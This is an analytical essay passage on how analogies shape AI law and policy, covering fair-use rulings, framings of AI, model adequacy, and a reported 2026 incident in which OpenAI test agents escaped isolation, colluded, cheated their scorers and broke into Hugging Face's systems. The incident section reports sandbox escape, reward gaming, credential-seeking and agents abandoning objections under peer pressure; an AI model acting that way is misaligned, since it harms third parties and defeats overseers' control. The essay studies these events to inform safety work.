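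Maas's examples aren't equally good evidence that the analogy mattered. The attack on cybernetics was part of an anti-American campaign that also targeted genetics, so Soviet politics might have held the field back whatever its central comparison had been. The European Union's AI Act uses methods from product safety law, but the EU already had those methods and the power to apply them, so its officials had a reason to choose them however people described AI. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, researchers found only bland metaphors in the Act, such as a journey and a tool.

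The US military's use of "cyberspace" raises the same doubt. For over a decade, the military described the internet as a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas writes that this had strong effects on institutions and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of his work, makes the weaker claim that the term helped justify the new command. If generals already wanted this role, the term gave them a good way to argue for it. To show that the term did more than that, a historian would need records of people who opposed a military role until they started to think of the internet as a place.

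Stone (2026) warns in *Narrative Frames* that writers on political metaphor can make their claims look stronger by citing experiments from other fields. Maas cites one such experiment, a 2011 study that described crime as either a beast or a virus. Later studies found a much smaller effect or none.

Even when nobody can show that an analogy caused a decision, we can check whether it supports the decision. Maas describes a dispute among AI researchers over whether to publish systems that others could misuse. Some compare their field to open science, in which researchers share findings whatever the risk. Others compare it to computer security, in which publishing a flaw helps defenders repair it. The security comparison depends on the repair being quick and inexpensive. A company can patch a browser in a few days, but nobody can remove people's tendency to believe convincing fakes, so publishing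 a system that makes such fakes may help attackers more than defenders.

### Schoolchildren and the market for books

US copyright law allows some copying without permission under a rule called fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to qualify as fair use if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose.

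Lawyers on both sides of AI cases have argued by analogy. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Critics of that description compared a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books to train the Claude models. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the training was fair use. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised compressed copies of the books, an assumption the collage comparison depends on. This didn't change his ruling, because the authors didn't claim that any user had received a copy from Claude.

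By Alsup's account, the authors themselves introduced the comparison with human learning. They argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid the model's training. Alsup replied that authors can't stop anyone from learning from their books, and that making people pay each time they remembered a book or drew on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable".

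Alsup returned to the comparison when he reached the market factor. He assumed the authors were right that language models would produce an explosion of competing works, but he thought their complaint was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original writing, not to protect writers from competition. Since he had already assumed that the competing works would appear, evidence of how many couldn't have helped the authors.

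Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta. He called Alsup's analogy "inapt" and argued that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He therefore examined a harm that Alsup had ruled out, market dilution, in which new books take sales from existing ones without copying their text. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated books would hurt sales of Agatha Christie, but he thought they could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

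Suppose 20,000 people a year each buy one of 100 gardening books, with purchases spread evenly, so each book sells 200 copies. Sales fall to about 194 copies each if former pupils of a writing class add three books, or to 20 if people using a language model add 900. Real readers don't choose evenly, but the example shows why the number of new books matters.

Chhabria also asked what would have happened if developers had trained their models without copyrighted books. If such a model still added 400 gardening books, each book would sell 40 copies, and the copying would cause only the further drop from 40 to 20.

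Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta. The authors hadn't mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no real evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found no noticeable effect on their sales shortly after Meta released its Llama 3 model. Chhabria said the authors had failed to show whether Llama could write such books, whether those books would compete with theirs, how many sales they would lose, and how much of the loss came from training on copyrighted work. He added that in many circumstances training without permission will be illegal. An author who read only Alsup's ruling would have had no reason to investigate any of these questions.

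### What the comparison changed

Comparing a model with a human reader can also be used against AI companies. Law professors who supported the authors suing Meta argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one. They concluded that the copying serves the book's ordinary purpose and so isn't transformative.

Chhabria disagreed with them for two reasons. A model learns by predicting missing words billions or trillions of times, which is not how people read. Anyone can also use the finished tool, so it can multiply creative expression far more than teaching one student can. A difference between the two things in an analogy can support opposite conclusions on different questions, as the scale of the technology did here. Chhabria counted it in Meta's favour when he considered the purpose of the copying, and treated it as a danger to authors when he considered the market.

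Outside the courts, people disagree about the facts both rulings depend on. *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, from the creators' organisation Copyright Alliance, calls the schoolchildren analogy absurd because of the speed and scale of generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) criticises Chhabria instead, and argues that AI has so far tended to enhance human research and creative work rather than replace it.

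These two rulings are the closest thing to a natural experiment on an AI analogy. The judges sat in the same court, applied the same four factors in the same week, and agreed that training is highly transformative. They disagreed about whether large numbers of new, non-infringing books count as harm. One explained his answer by accepting the comparison with schoolchildren, and the other by rejecting it. This is good evidence that the analogy affected which harm a judge examined.

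The two rulings are weaker evidence that the analogy determined who won. Alsup also relied on an earlier appeals court decision about competition, which might have led him to the same conclusion by itself. Chhabria rejected the analogy, and the AI company in his case still won. Either judge may also have formed his view of the market first and then used the comparison, or the objection to it, to express that view. Their written opinions can't show which came first, because judges write them after they have decided.

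### The litigation since 2025

The comparison with a reader didn't help Anthropic with the most expensive part of its case, because a reader's freedom to learn from a book doesn't include a right to steal it. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books for a permanent library, and Alsup refused to excuse this. Anthropic later settled the claims for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), and the settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each before fees. It doesn't cover anything that Anthropic's models write. The case against Meta continues over a claim that the company uploaded copyrighted books while downloading them.

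On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training was fair use. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a search tool on thousands of headnotes (editors' short summaries of points of law) from the legal research service Westlaw. According to The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the judges compared the tool with Westlaw itself, which ROSS openly hoped to replace. They found the use "minimally transformative, at best" and rejected the fair use defence.

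The appeals court found damage to Westlaw's existing business and also to the developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. The two California judges, Alsup and Chhabria, had both refused to count harm to a market for training licences, holding that authors have no legal right to one. Chhabria reasoned that counting it would be circular, because any copying looks harmful if the harm includes the fee that the copier didn't pay.

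The decision doesn't resolve the dispute over the schoolchildren analogy. ROSS's tool found passages in existing court opinions and generated no new text, and *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, Mondaq's analysis of *Thomson Reuters*, stresses that the court left generative AI for later cases. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) lists the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft among those still pending. OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that its training is fair use. No US court had settled the general question by 5 November, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

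### Electricity and nuclear weapons

Judges have to choose between analogies to decide a particular case, while governments use them to decide what to prepare for. Two of the most influential analogies imply very different preparations.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is like electricity or the internet. Maas's list separates two ideas that "normal" could suggest. One is that AI is "just better algorithms", so business can go on as usual under existing rules. The other is that AI is the new electricity, which draws attention to its effects on many industries, wages and inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view, and don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

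Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument concerns the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and then people have to reorganise their work, which is usually the slowest step. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy at a similar pace, which would give institutions time to adapt.

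They recommend resilience, meaning that society should be able to withstand harm from AI whatever its source. For example, a model that helps write an email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so they would rely more on email filters than on the model refusing to help. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a small number of systems.

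In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw on nuclear strategy. They argue that a country close to dominance through AI would threaten its rivals so badly that they would sabotage its project. Fear of sabotage could then deter countries from seeking dominance, much as fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of powerful models away from terrorists. Others have proposed an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Institute for Law & AI survey points out that such proposals are also analogies, since a body like the nuclear agency suggests different problems from one like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

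Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and two colleagues make a third comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They group language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for instance, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know and leaves out nearly all the detail. On this account, a chatbot's answer similarly summarises what people have written, and language models are not agents of any kind.

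| Comparison | Risks made prominent | Policies recommended or suggested | Forecast that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Accidents, misuse, inequality, concentrated power | Resilience, reporting of incidents, help for institutions to adapt | Large economic effects take decades |
| Nuclear weapons | Arms races, terrorism, one country's dominance | Deterrence, control of chips and weights, inspection | Rivals threaten or sabotage leading AI projects |
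| Cultural technology | Bias, loss of variety, no reward for the people who supply the knowledge | New institutions for checking information and sharing the gains | Models reorganise human knowledge well but add little to it without people |

The cultural account also bears on copyright. People who think of a model as a pupil ask whether authors may charge a person for learning, while those who think of it as a new kind of library or market ask how the people who supply its contents will earn a living. The second question is closer to Chhabria's.

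### Testing the comparisons

Some of the forecasts in the table can be checked sooner than others. Slow diffusion will take years to confirm, although researchers can already measure how many hours of work people do with AI, which is more informative than how many people have tried it. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction can be tested sooner, but a fair test of persuasion needs a task in which people lose something by agreeing, so winning an ordinary debate wouldn't be enough. If the prediction fails, the argument about slow diffusion could still be right, because it depends on how firms change and not on any limit to what AI can do.

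The cultural account's claim that models only repackage existing knowledge is too strong, because AI systems have helped people solve long-standing mathematical problems, as Mitchell reports. Defenders of the account can answer that mathematicians were using the systems to draw on other people's work, as they use a library. That answer would be more convincing if they predicted which discoveries the systems will fail to make unaided.

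The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons supports controls on chips more than it supports trying to recover a leaked model. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the necessary uranium or plutonium is scarce and hard to produce. Advanced chips share some of these features, since they are physical objects that few factories can make. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. The analogy is also weak for deterrence, because a country can't threaten a rival's project in time if it doesn't know the project exists.

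There is little evidence that any of these comparisons caused a government to adopt a policy. People who expect superhuman AI within a few years will prefer the nuclear comparison, and people who expect slow change will prefer electricity, so the analogy may only express a forecast they already held. But the electricity comparison adds to Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because the history of factories provides a reason for delay that others can look for in offices and hospitals today.

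### One set of talks with two names

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI. Washington called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). American officials said both sides had accepted their term, and Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, so the difference isn't a sign of open disagreement.

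The names "super intelligence" and "AI" are not analogies, but each frames the subject differently. "Super intelligence" draws attention to systems that could surpass people, and so to the danger of losing control of them or of the other country building them first. These worries conflict because the second is a reason to hurry. Stone notes that the familiar metaphor of an AI "race" emphasises speed at the expense of safety. "AI" is broad enough to include trade, fraud, medical software and the weapons that both countries already have.

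The governments agreed to talk while using different names, so the names can't explain why they agreed. Having two names may even have made agreement easier by letting each government describe the same meetings in the way that suited it at home. Maas observes that a vague term such as "ethical AI" can similarly bring together people who want different things.

The names could still affect what the officials discuss. A researcher could test this by comparing the topics each government proposed before September 2026 with those it proposes afterwards. If American officials were already asking for talks about loss of control, they probably chose the name to match their priorities. If they start proposing the topic only after the name appears, and Chinese officials then start to raise it too, the name may have had some influence.

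## Choosing a model for a purpose

Officials in Washington and Beijing can keep two names for the same talks because nothing yet depends on which name is better. The bank may have to choose between models of its assistant, because they may disagree about whether it should let the assistant issue refunds. It can choose by adequacy for purpose, which means judging a model by how well it does the job someone wants it to do.

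### Parker's definition

When a model's results match observations, scientists often say that the observations have confirmed the model. Parker (2020) objects to this in *Model Evaluation*. Scientists usually know from the start that some of the model's assumptions are false, and people who think of the model as confirmed may trust its other results, including ones that the false assumptions have spoiled. Parker would rather test the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

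A purpose can include requirements for how a model achieves it. One forecaster may want only correct predictions, while another wants predictions that are correct because the model includes the main causes. A trend line can satisfy the first forecaster but not the second.

Parker also separates succeeding once from succeeding reliably. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and she gets the right answer. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if she would usually get wrong answers to similar questions. The US National Hurricane Center needs more than this from a model of coastal flooding, because its forecasters have to issue warnings for every storm. The stronger definition is:

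A model is adequate for purpose P in context C if people who use it in C are very likely to achieve P.

The context covers who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances. One correct prediction about breezier instructions is therefore not enough to show that the bank can rely on the author model.

Parker argues that a model has to suit its target, user, method and circumstances together, whereas philosophers have mostly studied how a model relates to its target. A delicate physical model may be useless for teaching because vibrations in the building disturb it. Equations can be very accurate and still explain nothing to readers who can't see which terms matter. A forecasting model may do poorly because one of its simplifications magnifies the usual errors in its starting data, although it would forecast well from better data.

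The same model can therefore be adequate for forecasting and inadequate for explaining, like a complete copy of a language model's weights.

### Testing for adequacy

A direct test tries the model on its intended use, but this is often impossible. For example, scientists can't directly test a computer model's predictions of where radioactive material would go after a nuclear reactor accident unless an accident happens. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model would work at the reactor.

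Inspecting how a model works can also show whether it suits a purpose. A climate model that leaves out the movement of water within the ocean can't predict how that movement will change, even if it predicts other things well. Hausman compared this kind of inspection to having a mechanic examine a used car. But a fault in one part doesn't always make the model inadequate, because errors in different parts may reliably cancel out.

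Parker's main example is a Dutch study by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who had to rank policies for preventing floods and water shortages in the Rhine delta up to 2100. They built a deliberately rough model that ran fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme. They could not test the model directly because it covered several possible future climates, at most one of which will occur. Instead, they checked, for example, whether the model correctly showed when, in past years, important lakes had passed the levels at which damage begins. They also asked experts whether the simulated effects of changing the dikes were plausible.

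The team concluded that the model was adequate because it passed all their checks, but they didn't explain why those checks were enough. Parker says that philosophers still have work to do on how to combine such evidence. Her definition therefore specifies what people need to find out, but includes no formula for deciding when they have found it.

### Objections to the view

Adequacy may be too hard to establish. Nobody can be sure that a climate model will predict this century's warming within a stated margin, so Joel Katzav proposed in 2014 that scientists ask only whether a model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that we have no good reason to rule them out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve.

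That reply is fair, but a model's user could also give it as an excuse after any wrong forecast, unless they named the easier purpose before the test.

Another objection is that the view blames models for their users' failings. A very accurate model may fail only because its user can't understand it. Parker answers that the model is inadequate for that user but not for everyone, and that the best remedy may be to train the user or improve the method.

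Convenience will probably still matter when computers are much faster, though a critic might say that only accuracy will. Parker agrees that accurate models serve many purposes, but expects limits on what people can understand to remain. Bonini's experience supports her, since a faster computer wouldn't have helped him explain his simulated firm.

Finally, some scientists want an accurate description for its own sake. Parker counts this as a purpose too, which makes the view hard to refute, because any aim can count as a purpose. The view is useful in practice because it requires people to state their aim, which they often don't do when they argue about whether AI is "really" an agent or a parrot.

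### How much reliability is enough

Parker doesn't say exactly how likely "very likely" is, because that depends on what is at stake. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a related point in 1953 using the example of a manufacturer who tests a sample from a batch of belt buckles. The manufacturer needs to be surer that the batch is sound if the buckles are for seat belts than if they are for trousers, because a mistake would be more serious.

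Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that this could require a scientist to accept and reject the same statement at once. For example, a scientist might advise both a doctor and a vet on whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The doctor, who will inject children, needs much stronger evidence than the vet, who will inject monkeys.

The contradiction disappears if the scientist assesses adequacy for purpose. "This evidence is good enough for vaccinating monkeys" and "This evidence is good enough for vaccinating children" are different claims, and one can be true while the other is false. People's values help set the standard, but whether the evidence meets it is a question of fact, and wanting the vaccine to be safe doesn't count as evidence that it is.

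Speed can also be part of the standard. Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan discuss California's test of a quick method for assessing chemicals. The method made slightly more mistakes than the usual one. Suppose 100 chemicals are on sale and 20 are harmful. A slow method that never errs and covers 10 chemicals a year will find about 2 of the harmful ones in the first year. A quick method that is wrong 5% of the time and covers all 100 in that year will find 19 and wrongly label 4 of the 80 safe ones as harmful. The less accurate method is better for protecting the public that year.

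### When the maker doesn't know the user

Adequacy for purpose is easiest to apply when the people who build a model also use it, or at least know who will. In *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) argued that scientists should judge data, as well as models, by their fitness for particular purposes. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) replies that this can be a poor way to evaluate data when one group produces them and another uses them. Her example comes from software for studying microbiomes, the communities of microbes in places such as the gut.

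Bokulich and Parker had already discussed how researchers reuse data for new purposes, so they knew that purposes change. But Wallis identifies a practical problem that also affects models of AI. METR can't know whether a reader of its time horizons is an employer planning next year's staffing or an official worried about dangerous abilities. Bender and her colleagues couldn't have known that people would use "stochastic parrot" to predict which sums a chatbot would get wrong.

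Makers can still help by publishing the choices that might matter to someone else. METR did this when it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let the employer and the official each pick the figure that suits their purpose.

### A procedure for choosing

Suppose the bank's directors are deciding whether the assistant may grant refunds without a clerk. They should begin with the decision and the cost of each possible mistake. A clerk costs £4 per request, and the bank loses £50 whenever the assistant grants a refund that it shouldn't. The assistant is therefore cheaper as long as it wrongly grants fewer than 4/50, or 8%, of requests. The directors need a model that reliably predicts whether the error rate will be above or below 8%, even if it doesn't explain the assistant's behaviour in general.

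Next they should choose a test that resembles the intended use. In a trial with ordinary customers, the assistant wrongly grants 3% of requests, costing the bank an average of £1.50 per request. The analyst's tally seems sufficient for the decision.

But the directors should also consider that the tally doesn't account for changes in how customers behave. The customers in the trial didn't know that a computer could give them money. Once people find out, some will try to trick the computer.

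A second model is most useful if it leaves out different things. Adding another year of tallies would repeat the same omission. The author model ignores error rates, but it prompts someone to ask whether a character who is eager to please will stand up to an angry customer with a false story. The bank pays testers to find out, and they get a refund in 20% of their attempts. If a share *s* of real requests comes from people like them, the overall error rate is

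3% + 17% × *s*

| Share of requests that are attempts to cheat | Wrongly granted | Cost per request | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | £1.50 | Assistant |
| 10% | 4.7% | £2.35 | Assistant |
| 29% | about 8% | about £4 | Neither |
| 40% | 9.8% | £4.90 | Clerk |

None of these numbers came from the author model, but it led the bank to measure one of them. It also showed the directors that they should watch for attempts to cheat after they make the change. If these approach 29% of requests, the directors should bring the clerks back.

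### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone.

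"Agent" here is the industry's name for a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. A program can be an agent in this sense whether or not treating it as having beliefs and goals is the best way to predict it.

The investigators found that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to want information about the scorer, the program that would grade their work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR, had expected the more obvious motive, which was to steal the answers to their tasks. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists the agents' motive among five things she got wrong beforehand.

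For this finding, Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to label the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. According to the labels, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't check the labels carefully, and they say it was often hard to tell these two motives apart. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

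OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for answers, calling attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. But it also states that most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it, and this belief kept many of them going for days. Agents that already had the answer had little reason to steal it, so the two reports together favour METR's account of the motive.

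The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents had wanted the answers, locking them away more securely might have removed the temptation, but it would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers and wanted to know how the scorer worked.

### Four descriptions of one event

The following comparison is the author's analysis. METR and OpenAI didn't assess the event in these terms, and people who favour one of the models might apply it differently.

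| Model | Description of the event | Did it give reason to expect this? | What it asks next | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with goals | The agents wanted to pass and looked for information that they thought would help | Yes for the cheating, but not for agents that gave up their own chances to help others | Would they stop if they had accurate information about the scorer? | Reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible |
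| Simulated character | The network played determined hackers, and then loyal members of a team | Partly, but it would also have allowed them to refuse | Do different instructions bring out a more careful character? | Train a character that keeps to its limits under pressure from others |
| Normal technology | A company ran a powerful tool without its usual safeguards | Yes for an accident of some kind, but not for this much cooperation | Why did nobody act on the early warnings? | Isolation, monitoring and clear rules for stopping a test |
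| Trend curve | AI systems had become able to carry out long and difficult projects | Yes for the ability, but it gave no reason to expect them to use it this way | When will other companies' systems be able to do the same? | Strengthen safeguards before the next rise in ability |

The agent model does best at explaining the attack, the part of the event that looks strangest. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check that the agents expected, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. Someone who considered only what would actually help the agents would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. The intentional stance does better because it includes the agents' false belief that the scorer made this check, which accounts for much of their extra effort. Of the 100 agents, 66 were also labelled as having a broader interest in credentials or shared computing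 resources, which fits Omohundro's argument that such things are useful for almost any goal.

A simple version of the agent model, in which each agent pursues only its own score, makes wrong predictions in other cases. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents trying to free-ride on others' work. A defender of the model can say that these agents had adopted the group's goal. But that explanation is ad hoc unless it predicts something new, for example that an agent with an easy task would also abandon it to help strangers.

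The character model more easily accounts for differences between agents. OpenAI describes some agents that refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Another raised the same objection but dropped it when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. But refusals were rare. METR's investigators looked at 533 agents that were already in contact with each other before the attack, and over 90% quickly joined in. The character model fits both the refusals and the attack, but it gave no reason to expect those proportions.

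One later test is more informative. OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to break into computer systems during these tasks can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software. This supports the character model if the instructions caused the fall, and the normal-technology model if the software caused it by restricting what the agents could do. OpenAI reports only the combined result, so researchers would need to change the instructions and the software separately to find out which was responsible.

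Much of the event was an ordinary management failure, which is what the normal-technology model leads people to look for. OpenAI admits that the monitors it uses elsewhere weren't running during these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, and says that one of its teams had noticed related behaviour in late May. The tests were also flawed. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

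Still, treating the event as a security lapse leaves out why the agents were looking for a way around the rules. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Stronger controls help, but a company that relies on them also has to know how fast its agents are getting better at bypassing them.

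The trend curve could help with that, but people outside OpenAI had no point on it for the system mainly responsible. METR plots time horizons against release dates, and that system was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Cotra extrapolates from a less formal trend. She compares the incident with the cheating that researchers documented six months earlier, and feels that the incident is more than halfway to AI systems taking control. She thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Her warning is worth taking seriously because she knows the case, but "halfway" has no agreed scale, and two events are a weak basis for estimating a rate of change. Her claim about what agents will be able to do is easier to test, because a developer could measure that ability in a sealed copy of its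 systems.

### When to keep several models

A security engineer at OpenAI, a researcher who trains its AI systems and an official who plans next year's rules have different jobs, so there is no reason for them all to use the same model of AI. The engineer can do a lot with the normal-technology model, while the researcher needs to know why the agents acted as they did.

Their remedies are also mostly compatible. OpenAI says it is isolating its tests more strictly, monitoring agents' reasoning, rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. A company that can take all of these steps doesn't have to decide which model is right. If a step follows from several models that leave out different things, the case for it doesn't depend on any one of them.

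Even when two models give different forecasts, nobody needs to work out which is right if both forecasts lead to the same decision. In the refund example, the directors should let the assistant go ahead whether it will wrongly grant 3% or 6% of requests, because both figures are below 8%.

If one model implies 3% and another 12%, however, the cheaper option depends on which model is right. The assistant would cost £1.50 per request at 3% and £6 at 12%, while a clerk costs £4. If the directors find the models equally believable, the assistant's expected cost is £3.75, so they should narrowly prefer it. But if they could find out which model is right before deciding, they would choose the assistant at £1.50 or the clerk at £4, for an expected cost of £2.75. With 10,000 requests a year, that saving of £1 per request makes it worth spending up to £10,000 on a test that shows which model is right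 for that year.

### When a disagreement has to be settled

AI developers face a similar conflict over what to tell a system in training. The character model supports inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the system that it may exploit a flawed scorer, because cheating with permission doesn't suggest a bad character. The agent model gives a reason to forbid such cheating, because a system rewarded for beating scorers gets more practice at it and may continue without permission.

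A prompt can't both permit and forbid the same thing, so the developer needs evidence to choose. It could train two copies that differ only in this instruction, then give both impossible tasks in a sealed environment. Before the test, the researchers would write down which copy they expect to interfere more with the scorer and which to lie more about unrelated subjects. If the copy with permission interferes more but lies less, each model correctly predicts a different risk, and the choice depends on how the developer plans to use the system.

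Other disputes are about what caused past behaviour. OpenAI believes that its agents began to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to remove parts of the training data experimentally and see whether behaviour changes. Training a copy without the teamwork tasks would test OpenAI's explanation. If that copy still sought out other agents just as often, the company would have to look for another cause, and removing those tasks from future training would waste effort.

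When a decision can't wait for the experiment, people have to compare the mistakes they might make, including whether they could undo them. A company that delays a training run unnecessarily loses time and money. If it goes ahead too soon, its agents may break into someone else's systems, and the company can't reverse all the harm. In late August 2026, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones. Even someone who thought the normal-technology model was probably right could support a short delay like this. The case for waiting weakens as the delay gets longer, unless the smaller runs are producing evidence that could change the decision.
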